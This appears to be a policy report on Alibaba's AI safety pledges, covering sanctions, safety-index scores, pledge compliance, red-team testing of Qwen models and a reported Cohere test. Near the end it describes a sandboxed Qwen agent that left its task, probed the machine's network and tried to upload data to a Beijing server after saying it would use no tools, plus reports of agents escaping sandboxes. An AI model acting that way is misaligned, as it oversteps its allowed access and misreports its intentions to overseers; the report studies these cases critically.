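The US put ten Zhipu companies on the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. The stated reason was that they contributed to China's military modernisation through advanced AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules, and officials refuse these licences by default.

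A committee that includes the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which companies are on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

The notice does not mention the Seoul commitments. Zhipu did mention its safety standards in its reply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. It also said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business.

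MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) was less optimistic, predicting that the listing would damage business confidence and international cooperation and describing it as a drawback of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government. Alibaba, an investor in Zhipu, almost certainly knew about the listing.

Other safety work did not protect Chinese organizations from US trade restrictions either. In March 2025 the US government added the Beijing Academy of AI to the Entity List, although the academy belongs to CnAISDA. Elmgren and colleagues expected the listing to discourage exchanges between the two countries.

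In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, a decision with no obvious connection to the Seoul commitments. The Pentagon said it included Alibaba because of the company's affiliation with MIIT, according to Tang (2026), in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*. Tang does not connect the listing with the AIIA commitments, but a pledge sponsored by an MIIT-guided alliance was unlikely to reassure the Pentagon.

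The Pentagon's list is milder than the Entity List. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) explains that the list imposes no formal sanctions but restricts Pentagon contracts with Alibaba and, from 2027, purchases of Alibaba's products through third parties. Alibaba has sued to get off the list. In October 2026 a judge ruled that the company could keep American lobbyists who also represent Pentagon contractors, but Alibaba remains on the list.

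Zhipu, which signed in Seoul, received the harsher penalty, and earlier. Two cases can't prove that a signature makes no difference, and Zhipu may have gained some goodwill in Britain or South Korea that isn't on the public record. But American officials gave military reasons for both penalties, and a safety pledge doesn't address those reasons.

### How signatories and non-signatories score

In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, an independent assessment, Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87. The scale runs from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+), and both companies received a D- overall. If signing made companies safer, or made experts think better of them, Zhipu should have scored noticeably higher than Alibaba.

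The Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the areas that matched their expertise against fixed standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six. A gap of 0.01 is not meaningful, because one expert changing one grade by a single step could shift a score by about that much.

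| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 | C- |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 | D |
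| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | 0.33 | F |

Companies that signed without publishing a framework seem to have gained almost nothing. Zhipu and Mistral, which did this, have an average score of 0.61, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which neither signed nor published a framework, average 0.67. Four companies are too few to show that signing has no effect, but there is no sign of a benefit in their scores. Most of the companies with frameworks score much higher, although xAI scores below Alibaba, and the top three already had safety programmes before Seoul.

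The experts gave the four companies without frameworks some credit for signing safety commitments, though one expert dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". Two of the four, Alibaba and DeepSeek, didn't sign the Seoul commitments, so the credit must also have covered others, presumably the domestic AIIA commitments. If so, signing those may have helped Alibaba about as much as signing the Seoul commitments helped Zhipu. Both companies also gained a little for having dedicated safety teams.

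Zhipu had a slightly larger lead in the Future of Life Institute's previous index, from December 2025, scoring 1.12 to Alibaba's 0.98 and receiving a D- for safety frameworks while Alibaba received an F. Alibaba has since caught up without publishing a framework, though the panel and the indicators changed a little between the two editions, so it may not have really improved. Zhipu also answered the survey for both editions, while Alibaba answered neither, so Zhipu's greater openness does not seem to have helped it much either.

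The four highest-scoring companies are also the four that have weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments that earlier versions of its framework contained. One expert told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

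All four are still on the Seoul list, but by backing away from their commitments they have made it even easier for Alibaba to stay out. A foreign government would find it awkward to criticise Alibaba for never promising to withhold a dangerous model when the best-known signatories have weakened that promise.

### How companies kept an earlier pledge

The eight White House commitments of 2023 show how companies treat voluntary pledges on AI. Ten of the 16 companies that made those commitments also signed in Seoul.

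In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limited staff access to model weights. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

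The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The ten companies that also signed in Seoul averaged 63 percent. They include most of the largest AI developers, so their higher scores may have more to do with their resources than with respect for pledges.

Companies did best when keeping a promise also helped them sell products. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, met the standard for sharing information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The study also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

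These figures measure public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero for it. The scores are generous in other ways. Companies received credit for things they would have done without any pledge, and the half that had no image or sound models met most of the watermarking commitment automatically. The average of 53 percent therefore doesn't show that companies broke about half their promises or that the pledge caused them to keep the rest.

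Like the hosts in Seoul, the White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance. The study appeared in August 2025, too late to influence Alibaba's choice, but MIT Technology Review had published largely similar findings in July 2024, on the first anniversary of the White House commitments. By the time MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list, anyone at Alibaba could have read that companies were only partly keeping such pledges.

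### From pledges to law

Signing may still have value beyond scores and sanctions, because voluntary pledges can establish norms that legislators later adopt, and companies that stay out may lose the chance to shape those norms. When the Seoul commitments came out, Yoshua Bengio called them "an important step forward in establishing an international governance regime", as Computer Weekly reported. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the similarities between the Seoul and AIIA commitments could help companies around the world converge on best practices.

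Laws now cover some of what AI companies had promised voluntarily. The White House commitments were explicitly meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which was the central promise in Seoul. New York and Illinois have also passed AI safety laws, and the EU has its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

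It is less clear that Alibaba lost any influence by staying out. The Seoul commitments created no committee and gave signatories no role in drafting laws. There is no sign that legislators in Brussels or Sacramento listened to companies because they had signed, and they would probably have been wary of a large Chinese company anyway. Alibaba has more say in China, where, according to the Future of Life Institute, it contributed to the binding standards on watermarking AI-generated content.

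Writing a safety framework in 2025 might have made it easier for Alibaba to meet any later legal requirement for one. But Alibaba could have written one without signing anything, and Zhipu, which did sign, has not written one.

The EU's AI Act probably already applies to Alibaba. It covers companies outside the EU that put general-purpose models on the European market, and its obligations for these models took effect in August 2025. Alibaba offers Qwen models for download worldwide, so it would struggle to argue that it isn't in that market. However, the duties concerning severe risks apply only to the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model qualifies. Even if a Qwen model does qualify, Alibaba might be able to satisfy the regulator with unpublished documents.

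California's law would be more likely to lead Alibaba to publish a framework. Its full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Alibaba easily meets the revenue threshold, but it isn't clear whether any Qwen model meets the computing threshold. California might also have difficulty enforcing the law against a company based in Hangzhou.

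Neither law has visibly affected Alibaba so far. By June 2026, ten months after the European obligations began, it had taken no public position on the EU code and had not published a framework. Its lawyers may think the laws don't require one, or may not expect enforcement soon. But a regulator that can impose fines would give Alibaba a much better reason to publish a framework than the Seoul commitments did.

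## What Alibaba has disclosed about keeping the domestic pledge

Alibaba has published a good deal about how it protects its cloud customers' data, and independent auditors have checked some of those protections. It has disclosed much less about whether its Qwen models could help someone do serious harm. It made its most specific statements on that subject when it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026, almost two years after signing the AIIA commitments.

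Gaps in the public record don't show that Alibaba broke the pledge. The pledge commits signatories to disclosing their safety measures, but not to publishing test results or proving that they have kept each commitment. Alibaba also publishes a lot in Chinese and English, so this report may have missed some relevant documents. Still, outsiders can check only some of the company's statements.

### The 2025 disclosure exercise

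In July 2025, 18 companies described how they had carried out the AIIA commitments, according to CAICT, which does not name the companies. No entry by Alibaba has turned up, so it is unclear whether Alibaba was one of them.

Alibaba probably contributed to the exercise. The pledge had 22 signatories by then, including five that joined late, which Concordia AI lists as Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Even if all five contributed, at least 13 of the original 17 must have too. Alibaba was also on good terms with the organisers. CAICT thanks it, along with Tencent, Baidu and others, for helping with the January 2026 report that describes the exercise.

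Taking part may not have revealed much about any one company. The result was a list of 43 practices covering safety team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods, emergency response and other subjects. One practice per commitment from each of the 18 companies would have made 108 for the six commitments, so CAICT must have selected or merged them, or some companies left commitments out. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic", with no detailed insight into what individual companies did. Readers would have learned what signatories commonly do, but not how Alibaba tests Qwen.

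CAICT does not seem to have verified the companies' accounts. When it released the 2025 Framework that month, it promised testing and verification in an announcement on secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site. Six months later, CAICT still described such testing as something the industry could do in future, partly to ensure that companies' disclosures were true.

### Commitment I: safety teams and risk management

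Alibaba has people working on AI safety, but it is hard to tell how many of them work on Qwen or what authority they have. CAICT reports that Tencent and Alibaba have both set up bodies to govern AI safety. It mentions these bodies in one sentence and doesn't name them, although it names the equivalent bodies at Microsoft and IBM.

One such body may be Alibaba's laboratory for AI governance and sustainable development. It had more than 100 algorithm engineers when Alibaba announced it, according to uSMART's *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, an undated notice for investors. The laboratory's Green Net service, which detects risky content, had served more than 10,000 business customers. The notice also mentions action against people who harm merchants and shoppers on Alibaba's platforms. Much of the laboratory's work was probably content moderation and fraud prevention, so the headcount is a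 poor guide to how many people test Qwen for severe risks.

Alibaba's *Business integrity*, an undated page on its corporate website, says the board's Compliance and Risk Committee and Sustainability Committee oversee "relevant matters". These may include AI safety, since the page covers technology ethics as well as supplier management, privacy and cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify what either committee decides about AI. It gives more detail on general business ethics, reporting that all board members received integrity training and every employee passed an exam on the company's code of conduct.

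The pledge also asks each signatory to put someone in charge of safety, but doesn't ask it to publish that person's name. Alibaba's closest public match may be Qian Lei, a vice president who spoke about AI governance at a seminar in December 2024, though speaking for the company on AI governance doesn't necessarily mean being in charge of it. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (2024) reports Qian's claim that Alibaba had fully deployed security measures to make its large models more controllable.

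Whoever holds the job would need influence outside their own department. CAICT warns that large companies usually place AI safety in one business department, which then struggles to coordinate research, legal and technical staff in other departments. It does not single out Alibaba, but a group with businesses in online shopping, cloud computing and AI models could easily have this problem.

Alibaba does not appear to have published its risk baseline. CAICT uses the company as an example of managing risk throughout a product's life, with compliance points for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. But for frontier risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, CAICT's example in the same passage is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets risk levels for them. CAICT would probably have used a comparable Alibaba document if it had known of one it could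 cite. Based on CAICT's description, Alibaba's internal standards seem to be mainly about obeying the law.

### Commitment II: testing before release

Alibaba says that Qwen has passed a Chinese certification and that its own tests of Qwen4-Max found no serious danger.

Alibaba says on its business-integrity page that its Qwen models were among the first to be certified at the "enhanced level" under China's national standard for generative AI safety. The page does not give the date, the certifying body or the versions of Qwen that passed. The claim is quite plausible but unsupported without those details, which would presumably allow someone to confirm it.

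Even a confirmed certificate would leave much of commitment II unverified, because the commitment calls for red-teaming before each release or update. Alibaba has released hundreds of models, and a certificate for some of them doesn't show that it tested the rest. The standard may also barely cover severe misuse. If it grew out of the draft that Chinese standards officials published in October 2023, it mostly covers unlawful content, discrimination and commercial violations. A model could do well on all of these and still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

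#### What Alibaba reported about Qwen4-Max

Alibaba addressed severe misuse more directly when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. It said it had filtered the training data to remove offensive cyber capabilities while keeping defensive ones, such as finding and fixing software flaws, according to Jornal Económico's *Alibaba lança novo modelo de inteligência artificial com reforço da cibersegurança* (2026). It used dedicated datasets and adjustments after the main training to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026).

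Filtering training data can be a stronger safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because a model that has learned how to carry out an attack may still explain it if a user finds the right wording. But attack and defence are hard to separate in cybersecurity, since finding a flaw in order to fix it is also much of the work of exploiting it. Alibaba kept the defensive material, so the model may still have much of the skill the filtering was meant to remove.

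Alibaba gave Reuters the result of a test of writing secure code. Qwen4-Max scored 14.7 percent and its predecessor 8 percent, according to Radar Digital. This is a large relative improvement, but if the score is the share of tasks completed securely, the new model still failed about 85 percent of them. The test measures how often the model writes safe software for honest users, not whether it would help an attacker. The best evidence that the filtering worked would be a comparison of how well the model could carry out attacks with and without the filtering.

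Alibaba also told Reuters that it had found no evidence in internal evaluations that Qwen4-Max could significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the evaluations were done. A model might give a biologist no significant help but be very useful to a novice. Testers who spend an afternoon asking direct questions are also less likely to find a problem than experts who spend weeks trying to get around the model's refusals. And "significantly" needs a definition, such as a minimum improvement over what people can do with a search engine.

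| Subject | What Alibaba reported | What Radar Digital's account leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber skills | It filtered attack material out of the training data | How much it removed, and how well the model can attack with and without the filtering |
| Secure code | The score rose from 8% to 14.7% | Which test it used |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | It added dedicated datasets and further training | What the datasets contained, and any test results |
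| Help with dangerous tasks | Internal evaluations found no evidence of a significant increase | The tasks, the testers and the threshold for "significant" |

The Qwen team may have answered some of these questions in its launch post. Reuters did not independently verify Alibaba's conclusions, so unless the post includes methods and data, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement of its own model.

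Still, this is closer to what the Seoul commitments require than anything else Alibaba is known to have disclosed. Seoul signatories promise to assess severe risks before deployment, and Alibaba says it looked for one. It must also have had some idea of how much help would count as significant, even if it never wrote that down as a threshold. By late 2026, Alibaba was apparently doing part of what Seoul signatories promise to do, without having signed. This makes it harder to argue that such testing is beyond its abilities, though it doesn't show what the company could have done in 2024.

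The domestic pledge probably wasn't the main reason for these measures. The original AIIA text does not mention offensive cyber skills or chemical and biological weapons, although the 2025 Framework's wording on misuse could cover both. Stan reports that the changes followed scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026) reports that the launch came amid worldwide concern about AI and security. Alibaba had good reason to respond to both the scrutiny and the concern if it wanted to sell its new flagship abroad.

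Qwen4-Max is also easier to safeguard than the smaller, open Qwen4 models that Alibaba plans to release, because its weights are closed. Alibaba has not set a release date for the open models, according to Radar Digital. If they are trained on the same filtered data, some of the protection should carry over, but users could more easily undo the added safety training.

### Commitment III: protecting data

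Alibaba has much better evidence for the security of its cloud. Alibaba Cloud's *Security Compliance Practice Overview*, an undated guide for customers, lists certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and several audit reports by independent firms. Customers can download the reports after signing a confidentiality agreement, so a business considering renting Alibaba's servers can check the claims, but the general public can't.

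The guide also describes controls that match the wording of the pledge. Alibaba Cloud encrypts data in transit and offers encryption for stored data, and customers can supply their own keys. Employees who run its systems have no access to customers' content by default. Engineers must use a monitored gateway that requires two forms of identification and records what they do when they maintain those systems.

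These controls keep intruders and unauthorised employees away from stored files. They would do little to stop a model from repeating private information it memorised during training, which commitment III also covers. They also would not detect poisoned data that Alibaba itself had collected from the internet and stored securely.

Less information is available about how Alibaba protects training data. Lin and Zhang covered the subject for Alibaba Cloud at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference held in the month Alibaba signed the pledge. Their abstract, *Core Technical Interpretation and Best Practices of Responsible AI*, describes detection and protection that Alibaba Cloud can offer developers during data preparation, training, fine-tuning and use, but it doesn't record what the Qwen team did. When CAICT discusses cleaning harmful material out of training data, it credits Ant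 Group, which worked on a method with two universities. Ant signed the pledge separately, so this work doesn't count towards Alibaba's commitments.

Alibaba's work on Qwen4-Max suggests that the company can sort training data by subject on a large scale. Finding examples that someone has planted to look harmless is a different and probably harder task.

### Commitment IV: securing infrastructure

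The infrastructure commitment suits a cloud company best, because Alibaba would need most of these protections even if it built no AI models. Alibaba Cloud describes an intrusion detection system that monitors the edge and inside of its network and alerts a security team. It keeps most audit logs for at least six months. After an incident, it assembles a team of experts and later reviews the response. It also runs emergency drills adapted to the rules of different countries.

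Alibaba also says on its business-integrity page that its cloud unit scored highest in all seven parts of a security assessment of Chinese public cloud providers by IDC, a market research firm. Alibaba gives no date for the assessment, but it names the outside assessor, so readers could look for the original.

Strong infrastructure also helps somewhat against the severe risks in the Seoul text. Seoul signatories promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights, which the AIIA commitments do not specifically mention. If Alibaba protects its closed models' weights with the same controls as its customers' data, it may already do much of this.

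But customers are responsible for part of the security. Under Alibaba Cloud's rules, a business that rents only servers has to secure the applications it runs on them. If it installs an open Qwen model on those servers, Alibaba protects the data centre and the underlying platform, while the customer has to control who uses the model and for what. A business that runs Qwen on its own computers gets none of Alibaba Cloud's protections.

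The incident plan also mainly covers threats to the cloud platform and its customers, such as a break-in. A Qwen model could start giving useful instructions for making a weapon while the servers worked normally. Alibaba would then need a way to notice the problem, restrict the model and perhaps withdraw it. Zhipu described its plan for this to the Future of Life Institute, but Alibaba did not answer the Institute's surveys.

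### Commitment V: transparency

Alibaba is fairly open about what its models can do. It disclosed that Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters at a time. According to Stan, it also reported that the average cost of a task on its internal Work360 test had fallen from $4.43 to $1.67. The cost figure doesn't measure how often the model's advice is dangerous, so it doesn't show that Alibaba has met the request in commitment II for tests in fields such as medicine and law, even though Work360 covers 721 specialised areas of professional work.

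The company has also published information about how it trains its models. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, a December 2025 record of Alibaba's disclosures compiled by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes a technical report on the Qwen3 models. The technical report describes the stages of training and an increase in supported languages from 29 to 119. These details help developers choose a model but are less useful for judging its risks.

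Alibaba has been less open about limitations, which companies are also supposed to disclose under the pledge. It deserves some credit for publishing charts in which Qwen4-Max trailed its competitors on some tests. A customer can learn from them that another model might be better at command-line work, but not where relying on Qwen would be unsafe.

Alibaba's writing on safety is mostly general. The same December 2024 Wallstreetcn article reports that Alibaba had published a study with the China Electronics Standardization Institute on how to develop and govern large models. Alibaba had published such research three years in a row, so the series began about two years before the pledge. At the seminar, Qian Lei described making the models themselves safer and adding defences around them. Most AI developers could say the same, and the report of the speech gives no results for any Qwen model.

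In *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, an undated consultation draft on global AI governance, Alibaba and a Tsinghua University institute described large language models as a leap towards artificial general intelligence and said AI might change the balance of power between countries. Alibaba has therefore publicly treated the stakes as very high, but this general discussion doesn't explain what the company does to keep Qwen safe.

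Alibaba was already producing this sort of material when it signed. That supports the view that the AIIA commitments required little new from it, at least on transparency.

### Commitment VI: safety research

Alibaba's most easily verified contribution to safety research is Qwen3Guard, a group of models announced in September 2025 that screen text for harmful content. In *Qwen Goes to the Max*, McGuinness calls it the Qwen team's first safety guardrail model.

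A developer can run Qwen3Guard alongside a chatbot to check what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Alibaba trained it on 1.19 million labelled examples and released it in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, according to Instant Consumer Technology Team's *Inside Qwen’s Midnight Release*. One version, Guard-Stream, checks a response as the chatbot writes it, so a developer could stop a harmful answer before it is finished. Anyone can download the models and test them on their own examples instead of relying on Alibaba's results.

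Qwen3Guard could also count as one of the "appropriate" measures for open-source releases in commitment I, since it gives businesses that run open Qwen models a ready-made filter. But the filter is optional, so someone who downloads Qwen to plan an attack can leave it out.

The sixth commitment also covers bias and discrimination. According to uSMART, Alibaba's governance laboratory listed algorithmic fairness and explainability among its main research subjects, but the notice cites no findings. It is therefore evidence that Alibaba intended to do the research, but not that it publicly shared the results, as the pledge calls for.

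Loss of control is the largest gap. The original sixth commitment mentions uncontrollable elements in AI agents and robots, and neither Qwen3Guard nor the laboratory's listed subjects address this directly. The laboratory planned to work on training several agents together, but that is a technique for building agents, not for controlling them. Alibaba's researchers publish widely, so they may have addressed the problem elsewhere.

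Other Chinese companies may be no further ahead than Alibaba. When CAICT discusses tests for models that deceive their evaluators, it names only foreign organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the British group Apollo Research. CAICT evidently thinks such tests are important, but it gives no example of a signatory of its own pledge running them.

| Commitment | Alibaba's main disclosures | Where and when | Can outsiders check them? |
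|---|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams and risk management | Board committees; a governance laboratory with more than 100 engineers | Corporate website and investor notice, both undated | Mostly assertion; no risk baseline or named safety leader found |
| II. Model testing | Certification under the national standard; internal evaluations of Qwen4-Max | Corporate website, undated; model launch, November 2026 | Assertion, with one reported score for secure code |
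| III. Data security | Encryption, access controls and outside audits of the cloud | Alibaba Cloud guide, undated | Yes, by customers, for cloud data; little on training data |
| IV. Infrastructure security | Intrusion detection, incident response, drills and outside audits | Alibaba Cloud guide, undated | Partly, by customers, through the audit reports |
| V. Transparency | Technical details and benchmark results; general reports on governance | Qwen3 technical report, 2025; model launch, November 2026; governance study, December 2024 | Partly, for capabilities; little detail on risks |
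| VI. Safety research | Qwen3Guard | Public download, September 2025 | Yes, for harmful content; nothing found on uncontrollable agents |

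## What outside tests and counts show about the pledge

No outside check has shown whether Alibaba is keeping its promises to test its models and to be open about their risks. The most useful evidence comes from three organisations, each studying something different. CAICT tested nine Qwen models in July 2025 and rated at least five of them medium or high risk. In October 2026 the consultancy SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. The same month, a Canadian competitor reported that a Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test.

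### CAICT's ratings of nine Qwen models

Seven months after the first companies signed the pledge, CAICT released safety ratings for 15 models from three of them: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter on Chinese writing about AI, gives the number of models in each risk class but notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results. Still, only six of the models came from other companies, which limits how the nine Qwen models can have been distributed:

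| Risk class | Models | Fewest that could be Qwen | Most that could be Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| High | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Medium and high together | 11 | 5 | 9 |

One, both or neither of the two high-risk models could be Alibaba's. If the ratings had nothing to do with who made the model, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one of the two was a Qwen model, simply because Alibaba had so many models in the test.

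ChinAI describes the tests as assessments of coding models. In its January 2026 report, CAICT explains how it tests such models but doesn't mention the July ratings, which may have used a different method. The testers take code from real open-source projects, turn it into risky examples, and apply known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. This produces more than 15,000 malicious instructions, covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack. A model presumably does badly if it often writes the harmful code.

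This is closer to the severe misuse covered by the Seoul commitments than most Chinese testing is, which tends to focus on unlawful content. But neither source gives the scores that separate the classes, so a model rated high-risk might have obeyed one malicious instruction in ten or most of them.

Another CAICT finding has the same problem. CAICT reported that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200 percent under attack, but it didn't name the model, and ChinAI gives no starting rate. An increase from 1 percent to 3 percent would be a minor weakness, while one from 20 percent to 60 percent would be alarming. CAICT does sometimes name models, as it did when a joint test with Ant Group found that 6 percent of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories.

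The ratings are weak evidence about commitment II, under which Alibaba promised to red-team its models before each release or update. The commitment sets no pass mark, so Alibaba could have found a weakness and released the model anyway without violating the commitment. Some of the nine models may also be older than the pledge. And CAICT could have downloaded and tested open Qwen models without Alibaba's help, which would have taught it nothing about the company's own tests. Still, a dedicated red team should be able to find weaknesses that a standard set of known attacks exposes. If the models were released after the pledge, either Alibaba's testers missed the problems or the company didn't fully fix them.

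CAICT is also not independent, since it drafted the pledge, collects the signatures and runs the tests through the same industry alliance. ChinAI credits the alliance with getting companies to take part, and CAICT might find that harder if it named the companies whose models did badly. It still seems willing to find fault with signatories' models, as it put only four of the 15 models in its two lowest risk classes, but it seems less willing to identify the ones it faults.

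Results from the 2026 round may be easier to trace, because CAICT said it would issue certificates and publicise the results after testing. It invited companies to register models for tests in June and July. The tests cover coding models again, along with AI smartphones, the platforms on which companies develop large models, and agents that automate security work. A company that expects a poor result can choose not to register. The announcement came before the tests, so it doesn't show whether Alibaba entered or how it did.

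### SemiAnalysis's count of published results

SemiAnalysis looked at 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. According to Radar Digital, it found public safety evaluation results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine, or 1.1 percent, had public results by release day.

Radar Digital does not name the nine developers or give a separate figure for Alibaba, which was almost certainly one of them. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models. If SemiAnalysis counted each one separately, they would make up about half of the sample, and even if all 31 sets of results were Alibaba's, they would cover less than 7 percent of its releases. If SemiAnalysis grouped models into families, Alibaba's total would be much smaller and its percentage could be a good deal higher.

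The same choice affects the overall figure. Suppose a developer releases a new model in six sizes, each in a basic version and a chat version, and publishes safety results only for the largest chat model. Counting by family would give the developer a score of 100 percent, while counting every version would give it one out of 12. Many of those versions differ little, and separate safety reports would not tell users much. The 3.6 percent therefore probably makes Chinese developers look more secretive than a count of major models would.

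The period is also too long for judging the pledge, because Alibaba signed it in December 2024 and releases from the previous four years can't count against it. The published totals don't separate the years, so they don't show whether publication has since become more common or, because of the many new versions, rarer as a share of the total.

Radar Digital points out that the survey measured what companies disclosed, not whether they ran tests. A developer could have red-teamed all its models without publishing the results. That would satisfy commitment II and might not breach commitment V, because the pledge doesn't require companies to publish test results.

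The number of results available on release day is more worrying than the total. Commitment V is supposed to help people decide whether a model suits their purpose, but many developers start using a new model within hours, so results that arrive months later are too late to help them decide.

CAICT acknowledges that the industry has no agreed safety benchmark and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. Even if Alibaba published a score for every Qwen model, outsiders could not interpret the scores without knowing how hard the test was.

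### The attempted upload to Beijing

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* appeared on 26 October 2026. It is about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released two months earlier. People had already downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than three million times, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

Cohere ran the model as an agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no internet connection. The task, taken from a Microsoft benchmark based on the work of security analysts, was to write a rule that would detect malicious downloads. This is a realistic use of Qwen, since CAICT reports that China Mobile's Fujian subsidiary has built a security system around Qwen and other models.

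Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that, instead of writing the rule, Qwen3.8 looked through a folder of temporary files, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The sandbox blocked the attempt, so no data got out. Just beforehand, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

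*Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and that the model wrote the rule as asked when Cohere's researchers repeated the prompt. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. If the one-in-100,000 rate comes from the single case Cohere published, the true rate could easily be several times higher or far lower.

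#### Whether anyone reproduced it

Cohere's researchers reproduced only part of the incident. They gave the model the beginning of its own earlier output, including an unfinished command, and had it continue the text hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 percent of the continuations, the model tried to contact the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere considers this an attempt to obtain the keys, although ordinary cloud software uses the same address.

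The researchers then extended the unfinished command with an option for saving a download. Constantin reports that the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4 percent to 92 percent, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 percent to 23 percent. Most of the second increase follows from the first, because a command to save a download needs an address. If both figures are shares of all continuations, the proportion of addresses that were on the watchlist only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four.

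Critics similarly objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred on its own. Cornelißen notes that the published script only continues text from a point just before the web address and doesn't run any commands. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such steering, but it published only one record of that attempt, which stops before the result. In the later tests, the model also produced addresses for Amazon and Microsoft servers. VentureBeat found nothing at the storage address in Beijing, though the address might have existed at the time of the test.

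Cohere did not test other companies' models in the same way, which is probably the most serious gap. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether Qwen has an unusual problem or many agents occasionally behave this way.

#### Cohere's interest and Alibaba's silence

Cohere had a commercial reason to publicise the result. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) explains that Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI" and competes with open models such as Qwen. In the post publicising the result, Cohere also called on governments to set requirements for where models come from. This doesn't make the record of the test false, but it is a good reason to want independent confirmation, which none of the press reports mentions.

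Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, according to Cornelißen, and does not appear to have responded publicly since. The company is well placed to explain the incident because it knows how it trained the model.

The model most likely learned this behaviour by accident in training. Developers train agents on thousands of simulated tasks and reward them for completing them. If Alibaba's simulations regularly stored files on Alibaba Cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by default, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate, and there is no evidence that Alibaba built it in on purpose. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that the company's own models had also started finding creative ways out of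 their sandboxes.

#### Which promise it concerns

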